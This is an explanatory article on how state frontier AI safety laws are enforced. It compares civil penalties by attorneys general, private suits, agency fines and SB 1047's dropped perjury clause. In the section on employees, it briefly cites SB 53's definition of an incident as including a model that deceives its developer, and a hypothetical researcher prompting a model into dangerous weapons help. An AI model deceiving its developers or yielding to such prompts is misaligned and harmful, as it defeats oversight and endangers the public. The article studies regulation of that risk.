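# Why frontier AI laws rely on civil penalties sought by attorneys general

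## The ways to enforce a law, and the AI laws in question

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law regulating companies that build the most powerful artificial intelligence models, called frontier models. Each law requires the companies it covers to publish a plan for preventing their models from causing a catastrophe, follow that plan, and report serious incidents to the state. If a company fails to do so, the attorney general, who is the state's chief legal officer, may sue on the state's behalf for a civil penalty. This is money the company must pay to the state, and it doesn't require a criminal conviction.

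Legislatures can also make a breach a crime for prosecutors to pursue, let private people sue over it (a private right of action), or let a government agency impose fines. None of the three legislatures made a breach of the new duties a crime or gave the public a right to sue over one. The governors signed the three laws within ten months of each other, and the penalty clauses match closely.

### Four measures in three states

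The earliest of the relevant bills, California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), passed the legislature in late August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29 (FastDemocracy, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, 2024). The final text covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train (California Legislature, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, 2024). Their developers would have had to write a safety protocol before training began, build in a way to shut the model down, and withhold any model that carried an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. Yearly outside audits would have started in January 2026.

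Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect on January 1, 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework, a document on how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. It must also publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident.

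Much in these laws depends on the term "large frontier developer". *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text of the act in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation, defines a frontier developer as a person or company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), including the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material change. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control it, that it controls, or that share a controlling owner with it. A small laboratory that trains such a model therefore counts as large if its corporate group has enough revenue, but an independent start-up that spends heavily on computing and sells little does not. New York and Illinois use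 the same two thresholds.

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on December 19, 2025, and a chapter amendment to it on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Legislators agree to a chapter amendment in exchange for the governor's signature and pass it afterwards. The amending bill from the New York State Senate (2026) follows California on frameworks and model reports but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Large frontier developers must also file a statement of who owns them with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

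Illinois was the last of the three states to enact its law. Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 (SB 315) on July 6, 2026, according to the National Law Review. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as the bill is formally named, requires large frontier developers to file an ownership statement from January 1, 2027, and to have a framework and pay for a yearly independent audit of their compliance from January 1, 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the audit as the most significant difference from the other two states' laws. The start date of some other duties is less clear. The National Law Review says incident reporting also begins in 2028, but the act attaches that date only to the framework and the audit.

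As of October 2026, California is the only one of the three states where a developer could already owe a penalty for breaking its own framework.

### One broken promise, four routes

Suppose a large frontier developer publishes a framework promising that, before it releases any new model, an outside laboratory will test whether the model can help a novice make a biological weapon. A rival is about to launch and the laboratory has a six-week queue, so the developer releases its model untested, and nobody is hurt.

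The three laws list subjects that a framework must cover, such as risk thresholds and the use of outside evaluators, and leave the content to the company. No state told the developer to run that particular test, but the company has a legal duty to do what it promised in its framework. John Bailey defends this general approach in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), arguing that the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. Under this approach, whoever brings an enforcement case has to prove that the company departed from a framework it wrote itself.

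What else they have to prove, and who they are, depends on the route.

| Route | Who decides to bring the case | Standard of proof | Who can face the sanction | Where the money goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal prosecution | A public prosecutor | Beyond reasonable doubt | Companies and individuals, though only individuals can go to prison | Fines to the public treasury; sometimes restitution to victims |
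| Civil action by the attorney general | The attorney general | Preponderance of the evidence | Whomever the statute names | The state, sometimes a particular fund |
| Private right of action | The person with the grievance | Preponderance of the evidence | Whomever the statute names | The plaintiff and the plaintiff's lawyers |
| Agency action | The agency | Usually preponderance of the evidence, at the agency's own hearing | Whomever the statute names | The state or the agency |

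"Preponderance of the evidence" means more likely than not. "Beyond reasonable doubt" is a far more demanding standard, and a prosecutor usually has to meet it for the mental element too, which is the knowledge, intent or other state of mind that makes an act a crime.

**Criminal prosecution.** None of the three laws makes it an offence to depart from a framework, so a legislature would first have to create one. Suppose it became a crime to knowingly release a model in breach of the company's framework, and a company skipped a test that its framework had promised. The prosecutor would have to convince a jury that a particular person knew of the promise, knew that nobody had run the test, and approved the release anyway. That could be hard in a company where one team books the tests and another ships the product, because the executive who approved the release could say she thought the test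 had been run. If convicted, though, she could go to prison, which is not a risk in a civil case.

Perjury is the crime of wilfully stating something material and false under oath or penalty of perjury. If the developer had to certify its compliance under penalty of perjury, an officer who signed a certificate she knew was false would commit the crime by signing it, whatever the model later did. An earlier version of SB 1047 would have expanded the crime of perjury, according to the bill summary on LegiPlex. The enacted laws have no such clause, but they leave the rest of the criminal law in place, so a developer that lied to its investors about the test could still face a fraud charge.

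**A civil action by the attorney general** is much simpler. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer owes a penalty if it "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". The attorney general would use the framework and the release date to show that, more likely than not, no test took place. She would not have to show that anyone knew of or intended the failure, or that it harmed anyone. The severity of the breach affects only the size of the penalty, which can be up to $1 million in California. If the developer had also announced that the model passed its tests, the attorney general could add a claim for a materially false statement. The developer's state of mind would matter for that claim, because the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

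On this one point, SB 53 goes further than SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed. SB 1047's main penalty applied only to violations that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that failed to test a model might have faced no penalty if the model hurt nobody. But SB 1047 would also have let the attorney general seek damages and an injunction, a court order that could have taken the model off the market. The penalty clauses in the three enacted laws provide only for monetary penalties.

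The company pays that money, not the executive who approved the release. Frontier developers below the revenue line must also report incidents and publish basic facts about new models, but they would owe no penalty under these clauses for ignoring those duties, because in all three states the attorney general's penalty applies only to large frontier developers.

In Illinois, the penalties go to the Attorney General Court Ordered and Voluntary Compliance Payment Projects Fund. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that this fund takes in settlements and penalties from the attorney general's consumer protection and corporate cases. SB 1047 would have sent penalties to a similar law enforcement fund in California. SB 53 and the RAISE Act name no fund.

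The attorney general also decides whether to sue. In California and Illinois, no other official can sue for the penalty. New York's clause doesn't say that only the attorney general can sue, but it names no other enforcer and rules out private suits. If the attorney general thinks the skipped test is not worth a lawsuit, the developer pays no penalty.

None of the three laws has a **private right of action**, so the example here comes from Senate Bill 3180 in the Illinois General Assembly, a separate proposal on companies that disclose users' information without consent. Its clause, which is typical, lets any user "aggrieved by a violation" sue. A user who wins recovers the greater of her actual losses or a fixed sum, which is $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it acted intentionally or recklessly. The company also pays her lawyers' fees.

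Fixed sums matter for a breach like the skipped test, where no user can show a loss. A court might well decide that users of the untested model have suffered no harm the law recognises. If it decided otherwise, a million users at $1,000 each could claim $1 billion, a thousand times California's maximum penalty for one violation. Any one of them, or a law firm looking for clients, could decide to bring the suit.

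People can still sue developers without such a clause. All three laws preserve existing rights and remedies, so a person injured by the model could sue under ordinary negligence law, though not simply because the developer broke its framework.

**Agency action.** An agency can investigate, hold a hearing and impose a fine itself, and a company that objects can then go to court. New York and Illinois use this route only for ownership statements. New York's new office and Illinois's Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security can fine a company $1,000 a day for not filing its statement or not correcting false information in it, after giving notice and holding a hearing. Neither agency can fine a developer for skipping a test. New York's office must consider passing incident reports to the attorney general, but it cannot bring the penalty case itself. California's Office of Emergency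 Services receives reports but cannot fine anyone under SB 53.

### The exception for employees

In all three states, only the attorney general can seek a penalty for the skipped test, and she has to find out about it first. The developer doesn't have to report it as a critical safety incident, because those involve death or injury, a catastrophe that has happened, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The Illinois audits may catch skipped tests from 2028. Until then, the attorney general is most likely to learn of one from an employee who knows about it.

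California made an exception to the general pattern for whistleblowers. SB 53 bars a developer from retaliating against an employee who works on these risks and reports a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. If the developer retaliates, the employee can sue it herself. If she was dismissed, for example, she must show by a preponderance of the evidence that her report contributed to the dismissal. The developer must then show by clear and convincing evidence, a standard between the ordinary civil one and the criminal one, that it would have dismissed her anyway. SB 1047 would also have let employees ask a court for protection.

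The exception varies by state. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, so a New York employee would have to rely on other laws. Illinois's SB 315 bans retaliation and, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, also amends the state's general Whistleblower Act to protect good-faith reports. An Illinois employee would probably sue under the Whistleblower Act, because SB 315 creates no private right of action.

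Wherever she sues, her case is about what the company did to her. Only the attorney general can seek the penalty for releasing the model untested.

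## What each bill contained and what was removed

The bill texts support only a small part of the common claim that these laws are what was left after legislators gave up criminal penalties and private lawsuits. Early drafts of SB 1047 would have made it perjury for a company officer to lie in a safety certificate, and Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, removed that provision in August 2024. But the bill had civil penalties from the day he introduced it, and its drafts of March, April, June and August 2024 gave the public no right to sue. The larger cuts were to the size of the penalties and the orders a court could make.

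### SB 1047 in the spring of 2024

Wiener introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024. DLA Piper's *California's SB-1047* (2024), a law firm's summary from two weeks later, already lists civil penalties for violations. By August 22, the legislature had printed ten amended versions, five in each house, which are listed in the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024).

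*SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis for an April 2 hearing, describes the remedies in the March 20 version of the bill. Only the attorney general could sue. The penalty could be up to 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30 percent for a later one. For a model that cost $200 million to develop, excluding labour, the maximum penalties would be $20 million and $60 million.

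The attorney general could also ask the court for damages for "persons aggrieved", an injunction, a full shutdown of the model, or deletion of the model and its weights, the numbers learned in training that it needs to run. According to the committee staff, these remedies were available only in response to harm or an imminent risk to public safety. The penalty required neither, so if a developer skipped a test that its safety protocol required and nobody was hurt, the attorney general could have sought 10 percent of the model's cost but probably could not have had the model taken down.

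The perjury clause applied to a developer's safety certification. Before training a model, a developer had to decide whether it could rule out certain dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a weapon capable of mass casualties. A developer that could rule them out had to certify this under penalty of perjury to a new Frontier Model Division in the state's Department of Technology.

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the print of April 16, attached the words "under penalty of perjury" to three filings:

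- a certificate, before training, that the model was safe enough to be exempt from most of the bill's duties;
- a certificate, after training and testing, that the finished model qualified for the same exemption;
- a yearly certificate of compliance for every model without an exemption, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior.

Every developer that built a covered model from scratch had to sign under penalty of perjury, either to claim the exemption or, if it didn't claim it, every year.

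The same print includes a digest by the Legislative Counsel, the legislature's own lawyers, which treats civil and criminal sanctions separately. Counsel wrote that the bill would "punish a violation of these provisions with a civil penalty" and mentioned crime only in connection with the certificates. By expanding the crime of perjury, the bill would create a "state-mandated local program", meaning that it would impose costs on local government. The digest has to flag such programs because California's constitution requires the state to reimburse some of those costs. The flag, which read "yes" in April, is a useful check on whether a version of the bill widened the criminal law.

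The April amendments also weakened enforcement in two ways. The earlier wording required the attorney general to sue if she had reasonable cause to believe that someone was violating the act (she "shall commence" a civil action), while the new wording lets her decide whether to sue if she finds a violation (she "may bring" one). The legislature also deleted a general rule making defendants jointly and severally liable for penalties, which would have let the state collect the full amount from any one of them. It kept a narrower version for companies that had arranged their corporate structure to escape liability.

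These drafts gave the public no new right to sue, though two clauses could suggest otherwise. One referred to damages for persons aggrieved, but those people could have received those damages only if the attorney general chose to bring a case. The other required the Frontier Model Division to draft sample jury instructions for lawsuits over injuries caused by a model's dangerous capabilities. People could already bring such suits against developers under California's ordinary law of negligence. The clause might have made the suits easier to win, because the instructions had to take account of how rigorous the developer's safety protocol was, how it compared with those of similar developers, and whether the developer had followed it. In April the legislature replaced the clause's reference to injured individuals with one to actions "involving violations" of the bill's safety duties.

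### The promise of June and what followed in July

The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1, and the Assembly's privacy committee heard it on June 18. The staff analysis for that hearing, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024), includes the text of the committee's proposed amendments. They removed the exemption and the certificates that developers would have signed to claim it. They kept the yearly certificate, signed under penalty of perjury, and added another under the same penalty, due within 30 days of a model's first release. They also required the officer who signed the yearly certificate to describe how she had checked that it was true.

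The remedies hadn't visibly changed either. The staff summary lists the same 10 and 30 percent figures, damages, and power to order shutdown or deletion. It is a slightly weak source on the details because it repeats the Senate committee's summary almost word for word, including the "reasonable cause" wording that the April amendments had replaced.

Wiener's commitments to the committee included expanding whistleblower protections and "Restructuring the enforcement scheme in collaboration with the Assembly Judiciary Committee". The analysis does not indicate whether the restructuring would strengthen or weaken enforcement.

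The bill passed as amended on July 2 and went on to the Committee on Appropriations, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body that follows media law. The legislature printed the amended text the next day. The July amendments probably introduced three features of the final bill. It calculates penalties from the cost of computing power instead of the cost of development, lets the attorney general recover legal fees, and sets separate, lower penalties for the operators of large computing clusters. None of these features appears in the June summary of remedies or the sponsors' August list of changes, although the legislature amended the bill again on August 22 and could have added them then.

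Penalties were originally based on development cost, which could include data, failed experiments and anything else a company spent on a model apart from wages. The final text of SB 1047 counts only the computing power used to train the model, priced at average market rates for cloud computing at the time. This base is smaller and easier for an outsider to estimate, and a company couldn't reduce it by owning its own chips or moving costs around in its accounts.

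### The amendments of August 15

Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* has the fullest list of the August changes. Calvin was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the three organisations sponsoring the bill, so he had reason to present the changes as reasonable compromises. The final text matches his account of the changes to enforcement.

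The perjury clause was removed. Developers would still have filed a document every year and after each new release, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior, but it was now a "statement of compliance" and went to the attorney general. "The bill imposes no new criminal liability," Calvin wrote. The digest of the version that the California Legislature sent to the governor supports this, with "no" as the entry for a local program. Calvin added that the statements would be subject to existing law on false documents submitted to public agencies, so an officer who signed a false one could still have faced legal trouble.

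In the spring, the attorney general had to show harm to seek an injunction against a model, but not to seek the main civil penalty. By late August, the penalty was available only for violations that caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety. The legislature had also dropped the bill's own harm condition for injunctions. Calvin explained that courts would instead apply California's usual test, which requires a threat of irreparable injury.

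The final text no longer named shutdown and deletion as remedies. A court might still have ordered them, because the text allowed injunctions and "any other relief that the court deems appropriate". The attorney general could still seek damages, including punitive damages, but the clause no longer mentioned "persons aggrieved" or otherwise indicated who would receive the money.

Wiener also removed the Frontier Model Division from the bill. It would have advised the attorney general on possible violations. Calvin lists three of its tasks that passed to the state's Government Operations Agency: updating the computing threshold, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors. That list doesn't include drafting jury instructions, but the final text has a list very similar to the considerations that juries were to weigh. It covers the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer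 followed it and how it compared with its peers, as a guide to whether the developer had taken reasonable care. The "reasonable care" standard was also added in August. Developers had previously had to give "reasonable assurance" that their models posed no unreasonable risk, which sounds more like a guarantee.

Some of the amendments helped the attorney general, who gained the right to see unredacted safety protocols and audit reports on request and to seek penalties from auditors who knowingly misrepresented their findings. In the final text, those penalties and the ones for operators of computing clusters started at $50,000 and were capped at $10 million in total for related violations.

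The maximum penalties for developers were much larger. SB 1047 covered models that took more than $100 million in computing power to train, so even for the cheapest, the maximum was about $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. For a $1 billion training run, the maximums would have been $100 million and $300 million.

### SB 53

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, began in early 2025 as a measure on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. He added the duties for frontier developers that summer. An earlier version set the maximum penalty at $10 million, but the legislature cut it to $1 million per violation before passing the bill in September 2025.

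A cap per violation doesn't limit what a company could owe in total. If a developer broke five separate promises in its framework, the attorney general could argue for five penalties, but it is an open question whether a court would count five violations or one. The cap no longer depends on the model, so the maximum for one violation is the same for a $100 million training run as for a $10 billion one. The act has no higher maximum for repeat violations.

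SB 53 also did not revive the signed yearly statement. Instead, a large frontier developer owes a civil penalty for materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with its own framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. An honest mistake would not have been perjury under SB 1047 either, but under that bill's spring drafts, the officer who signed a false statement would have faced prosecution personally.

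SB 1047's final text provided that the attorney general "may bring a civil action", while SB 53 allows only the attorney general to bring an action for the penalty. California district attorneys and some city attorneys also bring civil cases in the public's name, so SB 53's wording excludes them as well as private plaintiffs.

### The RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315

Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the RAISE Act in New York in March 2025. The version that both houses passed that June allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for any later one. SB 1047's percentages would have produced the same limits for the cheapest model it covered, but New York's limits would not have risen with the cost of the model.

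The bill that the governor signed in December 2025 still had the higher maximum penalties. The chapter amendment, which brought New York's act closer to California's, cut them to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a repeat violation. The first amount now equals California's maximum, and the second is three times as high.

New York's legislators cut the penalties by 90% between the June 2025 text and the amended act. Neither version made it a crime to breach the developer's duties, and both ruled out private lawsuits.

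Illinois's SB 315, as signed, has no criminal sanction for breaching the developer's duties and no private right of action. The signed act doesn't show what earlier drafts contained, so it is not evidence that legislators dropped a tougher sanction.

### The versions compared

The table covers sanctions for breaching the developer's duties. It omits existing criminal law and negligence suits, which all four measures left in place.

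| Version | Who may sue for the penalty | New criminal exposure | Private suits | Civil penalty | Other court orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, March and April 2024 | Attorney general | Perjury, for false certificates | Employees only, over retaliation | Up to 10% of development cost excluding labour, then 30% | Injunction, shutdown, deletion, damages |
| SB 1047, June 2024 proposals | Attorney general | Perjury, for two certificates | Employees only | Same percentages | Same orders |
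| SB 1047, as passed in August 2024 | Attorney general | None | Employees only | Up to 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30%, if the violation caused harm or imminent risk | Injunction, damages, other relief; shutdown and deletion not named |
| SB 53, as enacted in September 2025 | Attorney general only | None | Employees only | Up to $1 million per violation, cut from $10 million | None in the penalty clause |
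| RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | Attorney general | None | None | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, cut from $10 million and $30 million | None in the penalty clause |
| SB 315, as signed in July 2026 | Attorney general only | None | None under the act itself | Civil penalty on large frontier developers; agency fines of $1,000 a day over ownership statements | None in the penalty clause |

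### What legislators removed, and what was never there

The perjury clause is the only criminal provision that these texts show legislators removing. They took it out of SB 1047 six weeks before Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, and SB 53 does not include it.

In August 2024 Wiener removed court-ordered shutdown and deletion from the bill's named remedies but still let the attorney general seek an injunction and damages. The penalty clause in SB 53, a year later, includes neither. Losing the court orders arguably mattered more than losing the perjury clause, because an injunction can keep a dangerous model off the market, which neither a fine nor an officer's conviction does directly.

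The penalties remained, but they are much smaller. The maximum for a first violation fell from about $10 million to $1 million for the cheapest model that SB 1047 covered, and from $100 million to $1 million for a model that cost $1 billion to train. These figures slightly overstate the reduction, because the final version of SB 1047 allowed the larger sums only after harm or when there was an imminent threat.

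None of these SB 1047 texts gave the public a private right of action, so Wiener did not trade one away during the amendments. Neither New York text included one, and neither do the enacted laws in California and Illinois. SB 1047 did let employees go to court over retaliation, and that provision survived the amendments.

SB 1047 never made unsafe AI development a crime. If a chief technology officer had refused to sign the yearly certificate because her company had skipped a safety test, she would not have committed perjury under the April 2024 draft. The company would have faced a civil penalty.

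## The perjury clause and the fear of criminalising research

Critics of SB 1047 said its perjury clause could send AI developers to prison for failing to predict what their models would do. Senator Wiener replied that only a deliberate lie would be a crime. He was much closer to the truth, but he left out a section of California's Penal Code under which a company officer might commit perjury by vouching for something she didn't know to be true. The clause could therefore have applied to an executive who gave safety assurances without knowing whether they were true, though it posed very little danger to a researcher whose honest forecast turned out to be wrong.

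### What developers would have sworn to

The earliest drafts applied the penalty of perjury to fewer statements than later ones did. The digest of an early version on LegiPlex describes the yearly certificate of compliance without mentioning perjury, although it says the bill would expand that crime. At that stage, a developer swore only to its decision, before training, that a model was safe enough to be exempt. Committee staff then suggested, in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), that Wiener "may wish to harmonize the certification process" with the one used before training. Two weeks later, the April 16 version attached the penalty to all three certificates, probably because of this suggestion.

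The June 5 print from the California Legislature sets out what each certificate had to contain.

Certification before training was voluntary. A developer could claim the exemption if it expected the new model to score lower on every relevant benchmark than a model that plainly lacked dangerous capabilities, and to be no more capable in general. It then had to swear to the basis for that conclusion. A developer that didn't want the exemption, or couldn't justify it, could still train the model if it followed the bill's safety rules.

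After training, a developer without an exemption had to test the model and file a certificate giving the test methods and results. The certificate was due within 90 days, and no later than 30 days after the model's release.

In the yearly certificate, the chief technology officer or a superior had to swear that the company had complied with its safety duties. The officer also had to describe the dangerous capabilities that the model had or "may reasonably possess", give the test results, and assess the risk that the company's safety protocol would not be enough to prevent harm.

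Some of this is fact, such as whether the company ran a test and what the result was. Estimating the risk that a protocol will fail requires a judgement about the future. Even the statement of compliance involved a judgement, because the company had a duty to hold back any model with an unreasonable risk of enabling a catastrophe. An officer who swore that her company had complied was in effect swearing that the model carried no unreasonable risk of this kind when the company released it.

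### What a prosecutor would have had to prove

SB 1047 didn't define its own offence. It relied on section 118 of the Penal Code, which covers any certificate that state law allows people to sign under penalty of perjury. To convict an officer, a prosecutor would have had to persuade all twelve jurors, beyond reasonable doubt, that:

- she knowingly signed the certificate under penalty of perjury;
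- it contained a false statement;
- the statement was material, meaning that it could have influenced the agency that received it;
- she made the statement wilfully and knew it was false.

Section 118 also prevents a conviction if the only proof of falsity is one witness who contradicts the defendant. An employee's testimony that the company had faked a test would not have been enough without supporting evidence, such as the test logs or an email.

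Under section 126, perjury carries two, three or four years' imprisonment. Most people without a serious criminal record would serve that time in a county jail.

Wiener's reply left out Section 125, which treats "an unqualified statement of that which one does not know to be true" as equivalent to a statement that one knows to be false. Read literally, this could cover much of what people say about AI models. For example, an officer might write that a model can't help anyone make a weapon when nobody at the company has checked, so she doesn't know whether the statement is true.

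But under California's standard jury instruction on perjury, a defendant who believed her statement is not guilty, even if she was mistaken. The two rules are compatible if section 125 applies only to people who know they don't know whether their statement is true, such as a witness who swears that a traffic light was red when she was looking the other way. On that reading, section 125 would cover an officer who made up an answer but not one who relied on her company's tests.

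It is unclear how a court would have applied section 125 to an engineer's judgement about a new technology, because people in the field are rarely certain of such judgements. But the section covers only unqualified statements, so an officer could have protected herself by writing what the tests found, what they didn't cover, and how confident she was.

The clause would also have given district attorneys a role in enforcement. Only the attorney general could sue under SB 1047, but elected district attorneys prosecute most crimes in California's 58 counties. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) mentions warnings that an ambitious prosecutor could use the perjury clause against developers. It also points out that prosecutors rarely charge perjury, and win convictions even more rarely, because intent is hard to prove. That may offer executives only limited comfort,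 since a failed prosecution could still take up years of their lives.

### The argument that honest researchers risked prison

Investors made the claim most loudly. *SB 1047 What You Need to Know with Anjney Midha*, an interview published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, warned that misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the state "could land a developer in jail for perjury". The warning is accurate if "misrepresenting" means lying.

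The start-up investor Y Combinator organised a letter claiming that under California's AI bill, developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* reports that more than 140 technology companies signed it. Brookings quotes a more extreme claim, that the bill would let the state jail developers for "the thoughtcrime of doing AI research".

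The reasoning behind these warnings runs roughly as follows:

1. Tests for dangerous capabilities are immature.
2. A safety certificate is therefore partly a prediction of how a model will behave, including after other people have modified it.
3. Careful and honest people will sometimes predict wrongly.
4. Anyone who signs a wrong prediction under penalty of perjury could go to prison.

The claim about testing was largely right. Researchers at Caltech said it was "virtually impossible" to show that no use of a model could cause a catastrophe. Brookings, which generally defends the bill, accepts that developers can't easily discover everything a model can do. *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* (Crouse, 2024) reports that eight of California's 52 members of Congress objected that federal standards for AI evaluations were still unfinished.

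In *Setting the Record Straight*, the bill's sponsors replied to the members of Congress that many leading laboratories had already promised the White House they would do this kind of testing, and that NIST, the federal standards agency, had published guidance in July 2024. This shows that companies could run tests, but it doesn't resolve the critics' worry that a good result might not rule out the danger.

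Critics also had a point that developers would struggle to vouch for a model before training it, although they exaggerated the problem. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* claimed that the exemption would force developers to "guarantee" that nobody could misuse their models. But the exemption was optional, and the June 5 print said that the "reasonable assurance" it required did not mean full or practical certainty. The California Chamber of Commerce complained of a catch-22, in which developers had to test a model before training it but could not test it until they had trained it. Staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee replied that developers only had to decide whether they could vouch for the model in advance, and expected that most could not.

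By June, legislators had mostly come to agree with the critics about the exemption. Staff of the California Assembly's privacy committee called it confusing to ask for an assessment of a model "before it exists", which helps explain why the committee removed the exemption. After that, developers would have sworn only to statements about finished models, though the yearly certificate still required an assessment of future risk.

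The argument fails at its last step, because a wrong prediction is not perjury unless the person who made it knew it was wrong, or perhaps knew that she had no basis for it. Wiener (2024) compared the certificate to a tax return or a driver's licence application, also signed under penalty of perjury, in his letter to both investment firms, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. "Good faith mistakes are not perjury," he wrote, and he said the same of incorrect predictions about a model's performance. He called the talk of jail a scare tactic.

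He also said that start-ups had nothing to fear, because of the bill's $100 million threshold for training costs. The threshold would have exempted nearly all the companies likely to sign a Y Combinator letter, but not a very well-funded start-up, where the chief technology officer might well be a founder who had worked on the model herself.

### The more careful version of the objection

On August 2, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied to Wiener with a better argument than the claim that wrong predictions could lead to jail. The firm conceded that he was "generally correct" that perjury requires purposeful conduct, but added that "wilfully" in California law requires only a willingness to do the act and knowledge of the facts, not an intention to deceive. The point about the word is fair but makes little practical difference, because the prosecutor would still have to prove that the officer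 knew her statement was false.

The firm worried mainly that the certificate's requirements were vague. An officer had to describe the "nature and magnitude" of the harms that a model might reasonably cause. She would have to choose which risks to mention and how to describe them, and the firm feared that a prosecutor might charge her for leaving out a severe but unlikely outcome.

A conviction on those facts seems very unlikely. Leaving a remote risk off a list isn't a false statement unless the officer also claims that the list is complete, and the prosecutor would have to show that the officer knew it wasn't. It is more plausible that, as the firm predicts, lawyers would tell officers to list every conceivable risk, and a regulator would struggle to find the ones that mattered. Section 125 makes this more likely, because the safest statement under it is heavily qualified.

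Andreessen Horowitz supported this with a study of financial reporting by Joost Impink and colleagues, which found that, above a certain level, more disclosure was associated with worse decisions by analysts. The comparison is limited because financial analysts read reports from many companies, while SB 1047 would have produced a few certificates a year for a division set up to read them. That division could have asked for a clearer document, but it would still have had trouble if a company's lawyers had given fifty risks equal weight when its engineers were worried about one.

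The letter also argued that the clause would have a "chilling effect" on developers and would favour large companies with plenty of lawyers. But a company that can spend $100 million on training can presumably afford to have someone check a yearly certificate. A chilling effect also depends on what people believe the law says. Some founders might have avoided the work if they wrongly believed that they could go to jail for a mistake, and the investors' own warnings would have been partly to blame.

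### Three cases

Suppose a company's yearly certificate covers whether its new model could help a novice make a biological weapon.

In the first example, the company tests the model for two months and finds nothing alarming. The chief technology officer certifies the results and says she believes the safety protocol is adequate. Six months later, an outside researcher finds a way to prompt the model into giving dangerous help. The officer has not committed perjury, because her description of the tests was true and her opinion was sincere. Wiener is right about this case, which is the one Y Combinator's letter was about.

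The June 5 print also protected developers that claimed the exemption by honest mistake. The developer still counted as compliant, and so avoided the bill's civil penalties, if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the ordinary safety duties. The officer did not need this protection against a perjury charge because she already had a defence.

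Suppose nobody has run the test, and the officer certifies on a hunch that the model "does not have" any such capability. If she also claims that the company tested it, she has lied about a fact and the case against her is simple. If she says nothing about testing, the prosecutor would need section 125. He would argue that she made an unqualified statement knowing she had no grounds for it, and she would answer that she sincerely believed it.

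It's hard to say who would win. Wiener's description of perjury as "an intentional lie" doesn't quite fit this officer, so critics could fairly say that the crime was wider than he admitted. But she is a poor example of an honest researcher punished for doing science, because she could have avoided all risk of prosecution by adding that nobody had tested the model.

In the last case, the company runs the test and the model gives a novice substantial help. The officer reads the results and certifies that testing found no dangerous capability. Anyone would call this perjury. The clause would have been most useful here, because the state would probably have no other way of knowing what the test had shown.

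A more careful officer might describe three reassuring tests and leave out the bad one. Perjury law is weaker here because it punishes false statements, and everything she wrote about the three tests was true. The prosecutor would have to rely on the certificate as a whole. The bill required her to report the outcome of the capability testing and the model's dangerous capabilities, so he could argue that she had falsely sworn that her account was complete. The email in which she decided to omit the result would greatly help his case.

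### The comparison with company accounts

American executives already risk prison for signing false certificates. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 906 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify that its financial reports fairly present its condition "in all material respects". An officer who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine. If she does so wilfully, the maximums are 20 years and $5 million. These prison terms are far longer than California's for perjury.

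A finance chief who certifies a company's accounts can look up how to record a lease or a sale, and independent auditors check her work against the same rules. In 2024 an AI developer had no comparable rulebook for deciding whether a model was safe, and the mandatory outside audits in SB 1047 were still years away. Supporters of the bill could argue that an AI executive should be able to sign a similar certification, but these differences weaken that argument.

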